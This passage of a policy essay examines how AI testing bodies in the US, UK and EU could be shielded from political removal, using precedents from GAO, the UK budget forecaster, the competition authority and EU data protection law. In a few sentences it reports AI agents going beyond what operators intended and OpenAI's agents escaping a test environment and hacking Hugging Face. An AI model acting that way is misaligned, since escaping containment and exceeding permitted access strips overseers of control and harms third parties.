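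The committee approved the nomination, but Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, would not let the Senate include it in a single vote on a group of nominees (Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*). Tillis objected to the skipped commission, not to Ueland, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026). On 4 December he was still refusing to speed up the nomination (Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026)). Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) reported that another Republican critic, John Curtis, had changed his mind after Ueland promised to protect GAO's independence. The nomination will lapse if the Senate does not vote before this Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will probably control the next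 Senate.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Prioritize the Comptroller General Nomination and Reform GAO* (2026) urged Republicans to fill the post of Comptroller General before the election because its holder would have so much influence over the next 15 years. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the rules that protected Dodaro will protect Ueland from the next three Presidents. More than a dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Public Citizen, want Congress to make the appointment itself (Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026)). There is a precedent, since Congress took over the appointment of the Architect of the Capitol in 2023.

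### An AI tester that works for Congress

An AI evaluation body in Congress could test any model that companies shared voluntarily or sold to the public. It could audit how federal agencies use AI, rerun CAISI's unpublished tests if it got the records, and publish its findings. It could also privately brief members on details too dangerous to publish. Such a body would have helped in 2026, when CAISI stopped publishing and Congress had no technical staff of its own who could say what the reports contained.

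The body could not license models, fine companies or write binding rules. Under *Bowsher*, Congress also could not order the Commerce Department to block every model that Congress's own tester had failed. The commerce secretary would sign the order, but the tester would have made the decision, just as the Comptroller General fixed the cuts that the President had to order. The secretary would need real discretion to disagree. Congress could still require the secretary to respond publicly to the tester's report by a deadline, as the transportation secretary must respond to the NTSB.

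Access to records would be a weak point for an AI tester attached to Congress. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, but in 2002 a judge dismissed a lawsuit by its head, David Walker, for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that Walker had no standing to sue. A congressional committee could subpoena a company's test results for the tester, but only if its chair or a majority of its members chose to.

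That dependence on the people who run Congress is the main drawback of the design. GAO works at the request of committees or because a law requires it (GAO's *Comptroller General*), and a member who requests a report can usually delay its release for up to 30 days. A committee chair whose state or district has an AI company's data center might never ask for a test of that company's models. Congress also votes on the budget every year. The President must forward the legislative branch's budget request unchanged, so the White House budget office can't cut it first, but no similar rule stops members of Congress from cutting it.

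Congress has closed a body of this kind before. The Office of Technology Assessment advised it on science from the 1970s, under a board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so the office still exists in law.

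A statute could make a body attached to Congress less dependent on whoever leads Congress. Mandatory tests and multi-year funding would help too, though a later Congress could take the money back. The statute could also let the senior minority member of a committee request tests.

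## The United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute, the competition authority and the budget forecaster

Parliament could give a British AI tester any of the protections from removal that the US Supreme Court has struck down, including the one in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because British courts cannot overturn an act of Parliament as unconstitutional. Under the same rule, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal the protection with one bill.

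British law protects the three bodies from political removal to different degrees. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statute of its own. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which polices mergers and monopolies, has a statute that limits the reasons for dismissing its chair. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the public finances and judges whether the government is keeping to its own budget rules, has the strongest protection, because ministers need the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair.

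### A large institute that ministers can rearrange

AISI is much larger than CAISI, with about 200 staff and roughly eight times the budget. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, counted more than a hundred technical experts among the staff. The Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at a time, but ministers can move money within a department's total, so this does not guarantee AISI the multi-year funding that would suit a tester.

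Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the institute's name and remit on 14 February 2025 with only a speech at the Munich Security Conference. According to the defense trade body ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. The government also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Parliament never voted on the change, but received a written statement ten days later, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

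The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, objected in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to AISI's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The group saw the government turning toward military uses of models that have security weaknesses. In practice, AISI's remit narrowed less than its new name implied. Answering a House of Lords question in October 2025, the minister Baroness Lloyd (2025, *AI Security Institute*) still listed risks from autonomous systems among AISI's subjects.

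The next upheaval was a government reorganisation unrelated to AISI's work. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and in his first week split responsibility for technology across government, as Ball (2026) described in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still had nowhere to go, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*. At the end of November, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website, on a page that still listed the institute as part of the abolished department.

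AISI's leaders have no statutory terms. The encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* names Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director in early 2026. By November de Zoete, who had advised the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak on AI, was running it with Burnikell.

Until the end of September, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI. No rule kept the two jobs separate. Holding both gave AISI's testers a direct route to the top of government, but the jobs can conflict. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan thanked Leung both for building the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up the construction of data centers. Someone with both jobs has a reason to stay on good terms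 with the companies that will use the data centers. Nobody has suggested that this affected any of AISI's tests, and Leung gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons.

### Publishing by choice, testing by invitation

AISI publishes a good deal, although no law requires it to. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September 2026, cited AISI's finding from May that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The statement also listed AISI among the organizations that had reported incidents in which their own AI agents went beyond what the operators intended. Since AISI reports its own incidents, it is probably not hiding much about those at other organizations. However, most of what it publishes concerns models from foreign companies, so it seldom embarrasses British ministers.

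The best evidence for keeping a tester close to ministers comes from the directors' letter of 29 November. De Zoete and Burnikell warned Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they stressed the uncertainty. Burnham read passages aloud to a committee of MPs the next day, according to a transcript posted by Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. His office published the letter that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). At the time, CAISI had published no reports for more than five months.

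Burnham wanted to publish this warning, though. He had already decided to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and he told MPs that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. He had also prepared four principles to announce, including checks on developers by independent experts. The directors could not have counted on him to publish a letter that undercut his plans.

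AISI also depends on the companies it tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in 2025. The memoranda are not legally binding, and they cover economic growth and the use of AI in public services as well as safety research. A minister who presses a company for access to a model may therefore also be asking it for investment.

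In 2024 a committee of MPs was already worried by reports that the institute could not get some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*; Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Jones reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. On 25 September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would give AISI its newest models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

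The dispute seems to have ended within weeks. On 12 October the government announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The wording suggests that the US government has some say in whether British testers see American models. British ministers' negotiations probably helped AISI here, and protecting it from those ministers would not have.

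### The promised AI bill

Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. Around the start of 2025 the government told a committee of MPs that it would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records this promise and another to publish proposals "shortly". Press reports cited in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* said the planned bill would turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

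Ministers then moved away from the promise in their answers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2026 *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, reported that the government had still not introduced the promised legislation. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 does let ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used the power.

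Pressure for a law grew that summer after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). In a House of Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

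The most detailed case came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised AISI's work but argued that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and halt their deployment. But it left decisions about which risks the country should accept to the government, answerable to Parliament and informed by researchers, rather than to testers. That would keep AISI a tester rather than a regulator, which makes insulating it from political removal easier to justify.

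Ministers have not settled how far AI rules should go. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on this in October. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the business committee, that every option remained under consideration, and in October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reported that he called such a law "not something any one country could pass".

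Reynolds has a point about access. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and a developer that dislikes British rules can launch elsewhere first. But two companies reportedly held back models in September when no such law existed, which weakens the argument. The argument is also against imposing duties on companies, which a statute for AISI need not do. Parliament could give the directors fixed terms, list the institute's tasks and protect its right to publish, all without requiring anything of Anthropic or OpenAI.

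### How the competition chair left

Reynolds was also business secretary in January 2025, when ministers replaced the chair of the CMA, a regulator that already had statutory protections. Under the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, the business secretary appoints the chair and may remove them only on listed grounds, such as incapacity or misbehavior. Ministers can publish a "strategic steer" on the authority's general priorities, which it must consider but need not follow. They cannot tell it how to decide a case. The law assigns the most serious merger cases to groups of independent panel members rather than to the chair.

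Marcus Bokkerink, a former management consultant, became chair in 2022 for a five-year term. In late December 2024 the prime minister, the chancellor (finance minister) Rachel Reeves and Reynolds wrote to the main regulators asking for ideas to increase economic growth. Reeves met the regulators in mid-January. On 21 January, less than halfway through Bokkerink's term, the government announced that he was stepping down. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, replaced him as interim chair. Reeves said Bokkerink had recognized it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission and strategic direction.

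Disagreeing with ministers about growth is not a ground for removal under the act. If Bokkerink had refused to resign, Reynolds would have had to allege misbehavior or something similar and perhaps defend the allegation in court. But a chair who stays against ministers' wishes still depends on them for the authority's budget, board appointments and any change in its powers. Resigning is usually less unpleasant and leaves no dismissal for a judge to review. Few officials will hold out as William Humphrey did at the FTC, particularly if they hope for another public post.

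It is hard to tell whether the change of chair affected the CMA's decisions. In March 2025, after more than a year of review, the authority concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was not a merger it could investigate. Critics saw this as yielding to ministers. But under Bokkerink the authority had already declined to pursue Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and its chief executive had begun rethinking merger policy before Bokkerink left. In October 2025, under Gurr, it used new powers to put Google's search business and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google under special supervision. Bokkerink's departure is more likely to affect future chairs, who know they may have to fight to serve their full statutory term.

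Ministers had a democratic argument, since voters had just elected a government that put growth first and a regulator's general priorities are a fair subject for politics. But the strategic steer exists to let ministers influence those priorities, and Parliament can read and debate it. Replacing the chair changed the authority's direction without a public document that anyone could challenge.

### The forecaster's charter

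Before 2010, chancellors published the Treasury's own forecasts, so the politician who set the budget also controlled the forecasts used to judge it. George Osborne created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, and Parliament gave it a statutory basis in the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011.

The chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility and the two other economists who lead its forecast. Each may serve at most two terms of up to five years. To dismiss the chair, a chancellor would therefore have to persuade a committee of MPs from several parties, elected by other MPs. The governing party usually holds a majority on the committee, so a dismissal could still go through, but it would be very difficult to do quietly.

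The act also gives the OBR the right to see, at any reasonable time, all government information it reasonably needs, and to get explanations from the officials who hold it. The OBR must produce at least two forecasts a year, publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. It has "complete discretion" over how it does this work, provided it is objective, transparent and impartial. But it must stay out of policy, and may not examine the effects of alternative policies.

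In September 2022 the chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. This was legal because the act required two forecasts a year but did not tie them to particular announcements. Investors sold British government bonds so fast that the Bank of England had to intervene, and both Kwarteng and the prime minister, Liz Truss, were out of office within weeks. Parliament closed this gap in the law with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which requires the OBR to assess very large tax or spending measures if the government announces them without first asking for a forecast.

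### A resignation over an early release

The OBR's worst mistake was a test of whether an insulated official can be held to account. On 26 November 2025 journalists found its full analysis of the budget online about an hour before Reeves began her speech. Staff had uploaded the file in advance to a web address that anyone could guess from earlier reports. The OBR's two non-executive members investigated with the help of a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. In their findings, published on 1 December, they blamed weak website security that had gone unfixed for years and revealed that somebody had also opened the March forecast early. Richard Hughes, the chair, resigned the same day.

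Hughes was accountable in the sense that matters to most people. An investigation made the facts public within five days, and he resigned, taking responsibility for an error he had not personally made. Reeves did not have to ask the Treasury Committee to approve his removal. But this depended on Hughes's sense of duty, and a more stubborn chair could have stayed until ministers and MPs agreed on grounds for removal.

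The government also had a reason to be glad when Hughes left, though the leak was a serious failure. On 28 November he had sent the Treasury Committee a letter listing what the OBR had told the Treasury before the budget. By the end of October the OBR's forecast showed Reeves meeting her main budget rule with £4.2 billion to spare, before any new measures. Days later she gave a speech about weak productivity that prepared voters for tax rises. Opponents accused her of misleading the public, which she denied. The consent rule had at least protected Hughes until he left, because Reeves could not have fired him for the letter without explaining herself to the committee that received it.

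### AISI under the same rules

The OBR's model would give AISI's directors a public hearing before anyone could remove them, which no official at CAISI has. It would also end arrangements like Leung's, in which one person both ran the testing and advised the prime minister. Parliament would have to choose which committee gives consent, and Burnham's reorganization makes that choice awkward. In September 2026 the committees chaired by Onwurah and Byrne were both questioning Narayan about AI.

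The right to information would help AISI much less, because the OBR needs tax receipts and spending plans that the government holds, while AISI needs models that private companies hold, mostly abroad. If Parliament copied the OBR's clause word for word, AISI could demand papers from other departments but not models from companies. A clause that covered companies would be a different kind of power, and it would run into Reynolds's objection.

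A duty to publish would help more, but the OBR's version is too simple for reports that might contain instructions for an attack. Britain has a better precedent in the Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of MPs and peers that oversees the spy agencies. The prime minister can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work, but the committee must state in its report that material has been removed. This arrangement does not prevent delays. In October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference, but he did not clear it before the December election, and it came out in July 2020. A law for AISI would need a deadline for the security review and someone other than a minister to settle disputes about what to remove.

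If AISI needed a formal vote or a full report for every finding, it would often publish after a model's launch. The OBR normally gets ten weeks' notice of a budget and works to a timetable that both sides know, but AI companies release models whenever they are ready, and some give outside testers only days. One solution, based on the 2024 budget law, is to require a report after a specific event. The release of a model above a set capability could oblige AISI to publish a short finding within weeks, or to explain that it never had access.

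A minister who could not dismiss a director might still get the director's security clearance withdrawn, which could defeat the protection entirely. Testers who study weapons need secret intelligence, and the government decides who may see it, so a director without clearance could not do the job. Britain has an appeals panel for people who lose their clearance, but it only makes recommendations. The statute would have to treat the withdrawal of a director's clearance like a dismissal and require the consent of MPs, who might need a confidential briefing on the reasons.

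An insulated AISI could stay in contact with ministers. OBR staff exchange drafts with the Treasury for weeks before each budget, and the office publishes a log of its substantive contacts with ministers and their political advisers. With a similar log, de Zoete and Burnikell could warn a prime minister directly, and outsiders could see who had spoken to them. The log would also record informal requests like the one the White House reportedly made to CAISI's officials.

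The effect on companies is the hardest to predict. Some might trust an independent tester more with their secrets, since it would not be negotiating data center deals at the same time. Others might share less with a body that must publish. AISI would also lose some of the bargaining power that seems to have restored its access in October, when companies were negotiating with a government that buys their products and regulates their markets.

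The consent of MPs would not protect AISI from the industry either. Matt Clifford chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that Parliament set at a distance from ministers. In 2026 he took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked Narayan whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by stepping aside from particular decisions. AISI would be testing Anthropic's models, so the statute should bar its leaders outright from working for a developer while they hold office.

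## The European Union: the AI Office and the independent data protection authorities

A British government with a majority can repeal any protection that Parliament gives AISI, but no EU member state can repeal EU law by itself. EU law requires data protection authorities, the national bodies that enforce privacy law, to act with "complete independence", and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has ruled against Germany, Austria and Hungary for breaking that rule. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models sold in Europe, has no such protection.

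### An office inside the Commission

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under that definition, reproduced in Springlex's unofficial online edition, *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, every reference to the Office means the Commission. The Office belongs to the Commission department for communications networks, content and technology, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Its staff therefore answer to that department's director-general, who answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology. The 27 commissioners, one from each member state, take the Commission's decisions collectively.

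The Commission is a political body, but the treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and a government cannot recall the commissioner it nominated. The Commission's president can make a commissioner resign, and the European Parliament can force out all 27 together by a two-thirds vote. The AI Office is therefore fairly well protected from national governments such as those of France or Hungary, but not from the Commission's own priorities, which include trade with the United States and the growth of a European AI industry.

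Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have had duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission has since been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it can also require a provider to take a model off the market.

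The AI Office can now demand access that AISI has to negotiate for. On 24 August the Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

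The Office is small for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Politis put the combined staff of that unit and the regulation and compliance unit at 71, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission decides how many of its staff to assign to this work, so it could weaken enforcement without overruling any of the Office's decisions.

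### The scientific panel

On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 outside experts to a panel that gives the Office some independent advice on risks, testing methods and which models should face the strictest rules. The panel resembles an evaluation body more than the Office does.

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or is among the most dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative and send it if a simple majority agrees. The Commission cannot stop them from voting. But an alert only allows the Commission to act and does not require it to.

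The same rules leave the panel dependent on the Commission in less visible ways. Members have for-cause protection during their terms, since the Commission can dismiss them only if they resign or break rules such as those on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. But the Commission chooses members for renewable two-year terms, so a member who hopes to stay has a reason to avoid annoying it. Members receive pay for tasks the AI Office requests but not for alerts they start themselves. A request for a company's data needs the support of a third of the panel, and the Office can refuse it.

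The panel doesn't fully control publication either. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets or harm the "strategic interests of the Union", a phrase broad enough to cover a trade dispute. The list of documents it must publish does not include alerts. The panel can, however, hold public-interest hearings with outside groups, and the Commission must publish the conclusions.

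The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than Britain's arrangements for AISI. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Nobody has yet seen how the panel behaves when its view is unwelcome. It first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

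### What Article 70 asks of national authorities

Member states enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, particularly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. Under Article 70, each state must name at least one authority to supervise AI on its market and one to approve the private bodies that certify AI systems. The amended text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 70*, requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". States must give them enough money and expert staff, review those needs every year and report on them to the Commission every two years.

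Article 70 of the AI Act protects the way an authority makes decisions more than the people who make them. It does not set a minimum term for the head, list grounds for dismissal, require a separate budget or expressly forbid ministers to give instructions. It also lets a state designate an existing body as its authority. Italy gave market supervision to its cybersecurity agency, which answers to the prime minister, and Spain created a new agency attached to a ministry.

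The Act sets stricter independence rules for supervisors where the state itself is most likely to break the law. States must assign supervision of AI used in law enforcement, border control and the courts to their data protection authority or to a body that meets the same standard of independence. The German government therefore proposed a separate independent chamber for these uses inside the federal network regulator, which would handle most other AI supervision.

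Many governments were slow to name their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and Euronews (2025) reported the day before that many were set to miss it. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites. A government that doesn't want independent oversight can evidently put it off by delaying the creation of the authority.

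In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, partly because of these delays. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In Article 70, it changed only a paragraph about guidance for companies and kept the wording on independence, but it reduced the number of systems that wording covers.

The AI Office is now the only supervisor of most AI systems, such as chatbots, that run on their developer's own model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise several areas, including critical infrastructure, banks, police and courts. Outside those areas, a national authority that suspects a breach in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.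 The amendment therefore moved supervision of some of the most widely used AI products from authorities that EU law requires to be independent to an office with no such requirement.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, Europe's data protection bodies asked for stronger guarantees of independence in the Office's supervision, according to MediaLaws' *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The final text promises the Office "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure, and gives companies under investigation a right to see the file and answer the charges. It does not guarantee the Office's independence from the rest of the Commission. It requires the Office to publish its decision when it closes a formal case against an AI system, even if it found no breach. The Office would therefore have to drop a case publicly, but this does not help if it never opens one.

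### What "complete independence" requires

Data protection law rests on the opposite assumption, that governments will interfere if the law lets them. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets out what that independence requires. An authority's members may neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. They serve for at least four years, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authority chooses its own staff, and it alone directs them. It has a separate public budget, and the state must give it the money, people and premises it needs, though auditors may examine its spending.

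The Court of Justice had already worked out much of this under a 1995 law, which said only that the authorities "shall act with complete independence". Germany argued that this meant independence from the companies they supervised. The governments of its 16 states could scrutinize the authorities that oversaw private companies and overturn their decisions. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court held that this broke the law even if no government ever used the power. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough, because officials might adjust their decisions in advance. The judges noted that a state government might want to go easy on a company that mattered to the local economy. A minister who has just announced a data center has a similar incentive.

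Germany also argued that democracy requires officials who apply the law to citizens to answer to a minister who answers to parliament, an argument close to the one that prevailed in the United States in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court replied that an authority could be accountable without a minister directing its cases, because parliament could appoint its leaders, define its powers and require it to report, and judges reviewed its decisions. This reply is convincing for a body that applies detailed legislation, but less so for one that has to decide for itself how much AI risk a society should accept.

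Austria had gone further than Germany by freeing its data protection commission from ministers' instructions. But the official who managed the commission's daily work was a civil servant in the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, as were the rest of its staff. The chancellor also had a right to information about everything the commission did. In *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court held that all three arrangements violated the rule. An official who depends on a ministry for promotion may show what the judges called "prior compliance", obeying before anyone gives an order.

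No AI safety institute inside a ministry would meet the Austrian standard, including CAISI and Japan's institute. The AI Office would also fail it, even though it is part of the Commission, which brought all three of these cases.

### Abolishing the office to remove the official

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri data protection commissioner in September 2008 for six years. Viktor Orbán's government came to power in 2010 and wrote a new constitution, which took effect on 1 January 2012. An accompanying law replaced the commissioner with a new data protection authority. Jóri's office ceased to exist on 31 December 2011, almost three years before his term was due to end. The country's president, acting on Orbán's proposal, appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead the new authority for nine years.

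The government could say that it had not dismissed anyone. It argued that it had changed the institutional model, as every state may, and that Jóri could not finish a term in an office that no longer existed. It also argued that reversing the change would cut short the term of the new head, who was entitled to independence too.

The Court of Justice rejected this in *Commission v Hungary* on 8 April 2014. It held that a state may reorganize its data protection authority but must respect the term of the person in office. Early removal is lawful only on the grounds and with the safeguards that the law already provides. The judges again feared prior compliance, because any government could otherwise threaten to reorganize an authority whenever it disliked the head's decisions.

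This closed a gap, because a removal clause gives little protection if the legislature can abolish the post and recreate it under another name. The Court applied similar reasoning in 2016 after Spain merged its telecommunications regulator into a larger body and ended two members' terms early. It held in *Ormaetxea Garai* that a merger did not justify ending terms early without rules to protect the members.

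The Court can declare that a state has broken EU law and later fine it for not complying, but it cannot reinstate a national official, so the ruling could not return Jóri to office. The judgment came more than two years after Jóri left, when fewer than six months of the original term remained. Jóri eventually received compensation, and Péterfalvi stayed in charge for more than a decade. Franklin Roosevelt's dispute with William Humphrey had ended in much the same way.

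András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, lost his post in the same constitutional overhaul after publicly criticizing the government's judicial reforms. Parliament renamed the court and set a new qualification for its president that Baka did not meet. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for Baka in 2016, but again the ruling did not restore him to office.

For an AI testing body, abolition may be a bigger risk than dismissal, since governments have already renamed and rearranged these bodies several times. A founding law should say that the body's head keeps the post, for the rest of the original term, in any successor that takes over its work. The head would also need a court that can act quickly. Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because a judge ordered it within weeks, whereas no interim order kept Jóri in office.

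### What EU law can and cannot protect

The independence that EU law gives data protection authorities is hard to remove. Hungary could not have repealed the requirement of "complete independence" even with a new constitution. Amending the GDPR takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most governments. Even if the GDPR were amended, the treaties would still require an independent authority, and all 27 states would have to agree to change them. The treaties do not protect the AI Act's own authorities in a comparable way, and the EU amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force.

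An official who loses a post depends largely on the Commission to enforce the protection by suing the government responsible, and the Commission has other dealings with that government. The Commission also cannot sue itself over the AI Office.

Governments that cannot dismiss an authority's head can still underfund the authority. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in 2024 that many data protection authorities lacked the staff and money to do all their work. The law requires adequate resources, but a court would find it much harder to decide whether an authority has enough investigators than whether a government ended a term early. The AI Office's new guarantee has the same weakness.

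Independence does not make an authority quick or bold either. Ireland's authority supervises most of the large American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, nearly ten years after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems first complained about such transfers. Two cases at the Court of Justice took up part of that time. The Irish authority had not wanted to impose a fine, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, outvoted it. This design is useful because authorities from other countries can correct one that is too close to an industry without involving any minister.

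Governments also still choose who runs these authorities. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of its three data protection commissioners, and civil society groups objected. The rules that protect regulators from removal also protect any who favour the companies they regulate. The EU's data protection supervisor oversees the Commission and other EU institutions, and the last supervisor's term ended in December 2024. Parliament and the member states' governments then backed different candidates, and the old supervisor was still in place a year later.

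### Trade pressure from Washington

The most serious pressure on AI enforcement comes from outside the EU. Most leading models come from American companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that large European antitrust fines on such companies have annoyed President Trump. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned that the Trump administration might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Virkkunen has pledged to keep enforcing the rules (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

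The Commission's handling of Google shows how such pressure can delay a competition decision. In September 2025 it was about to fine the company over its advertising business when the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected, reportedly because the EU was waiting for the United States to cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission still announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Šefčovič would have had no right to intervene if a data protection authority had been handling the case.

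If enforcement moved out of the Commission, Washington could still impose tariffs on European exporters over an independent regulator's decision, and the regulator would not have to answer to the workers who lost their jobs. There is a reasonable case for letting someone weigh that harm. But a foreign government would gain less by threatening the Commission if the Commission could truthfully say that it had no power over a fine.

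### A regulator outside the Commission

Europeans have argued over this choice for decades. In the 1990s Germany wanted an independent European cartel office to take over competition cases from the Commission, but did not get one. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed a version of the AI Act that would have made the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality, an executive director and a management board made up mainly of national authorities. That office would mostly have coordinated and advised. In the final negotiations the EU gave the Office much stronger powers over AI models but kept it inside the Commission.

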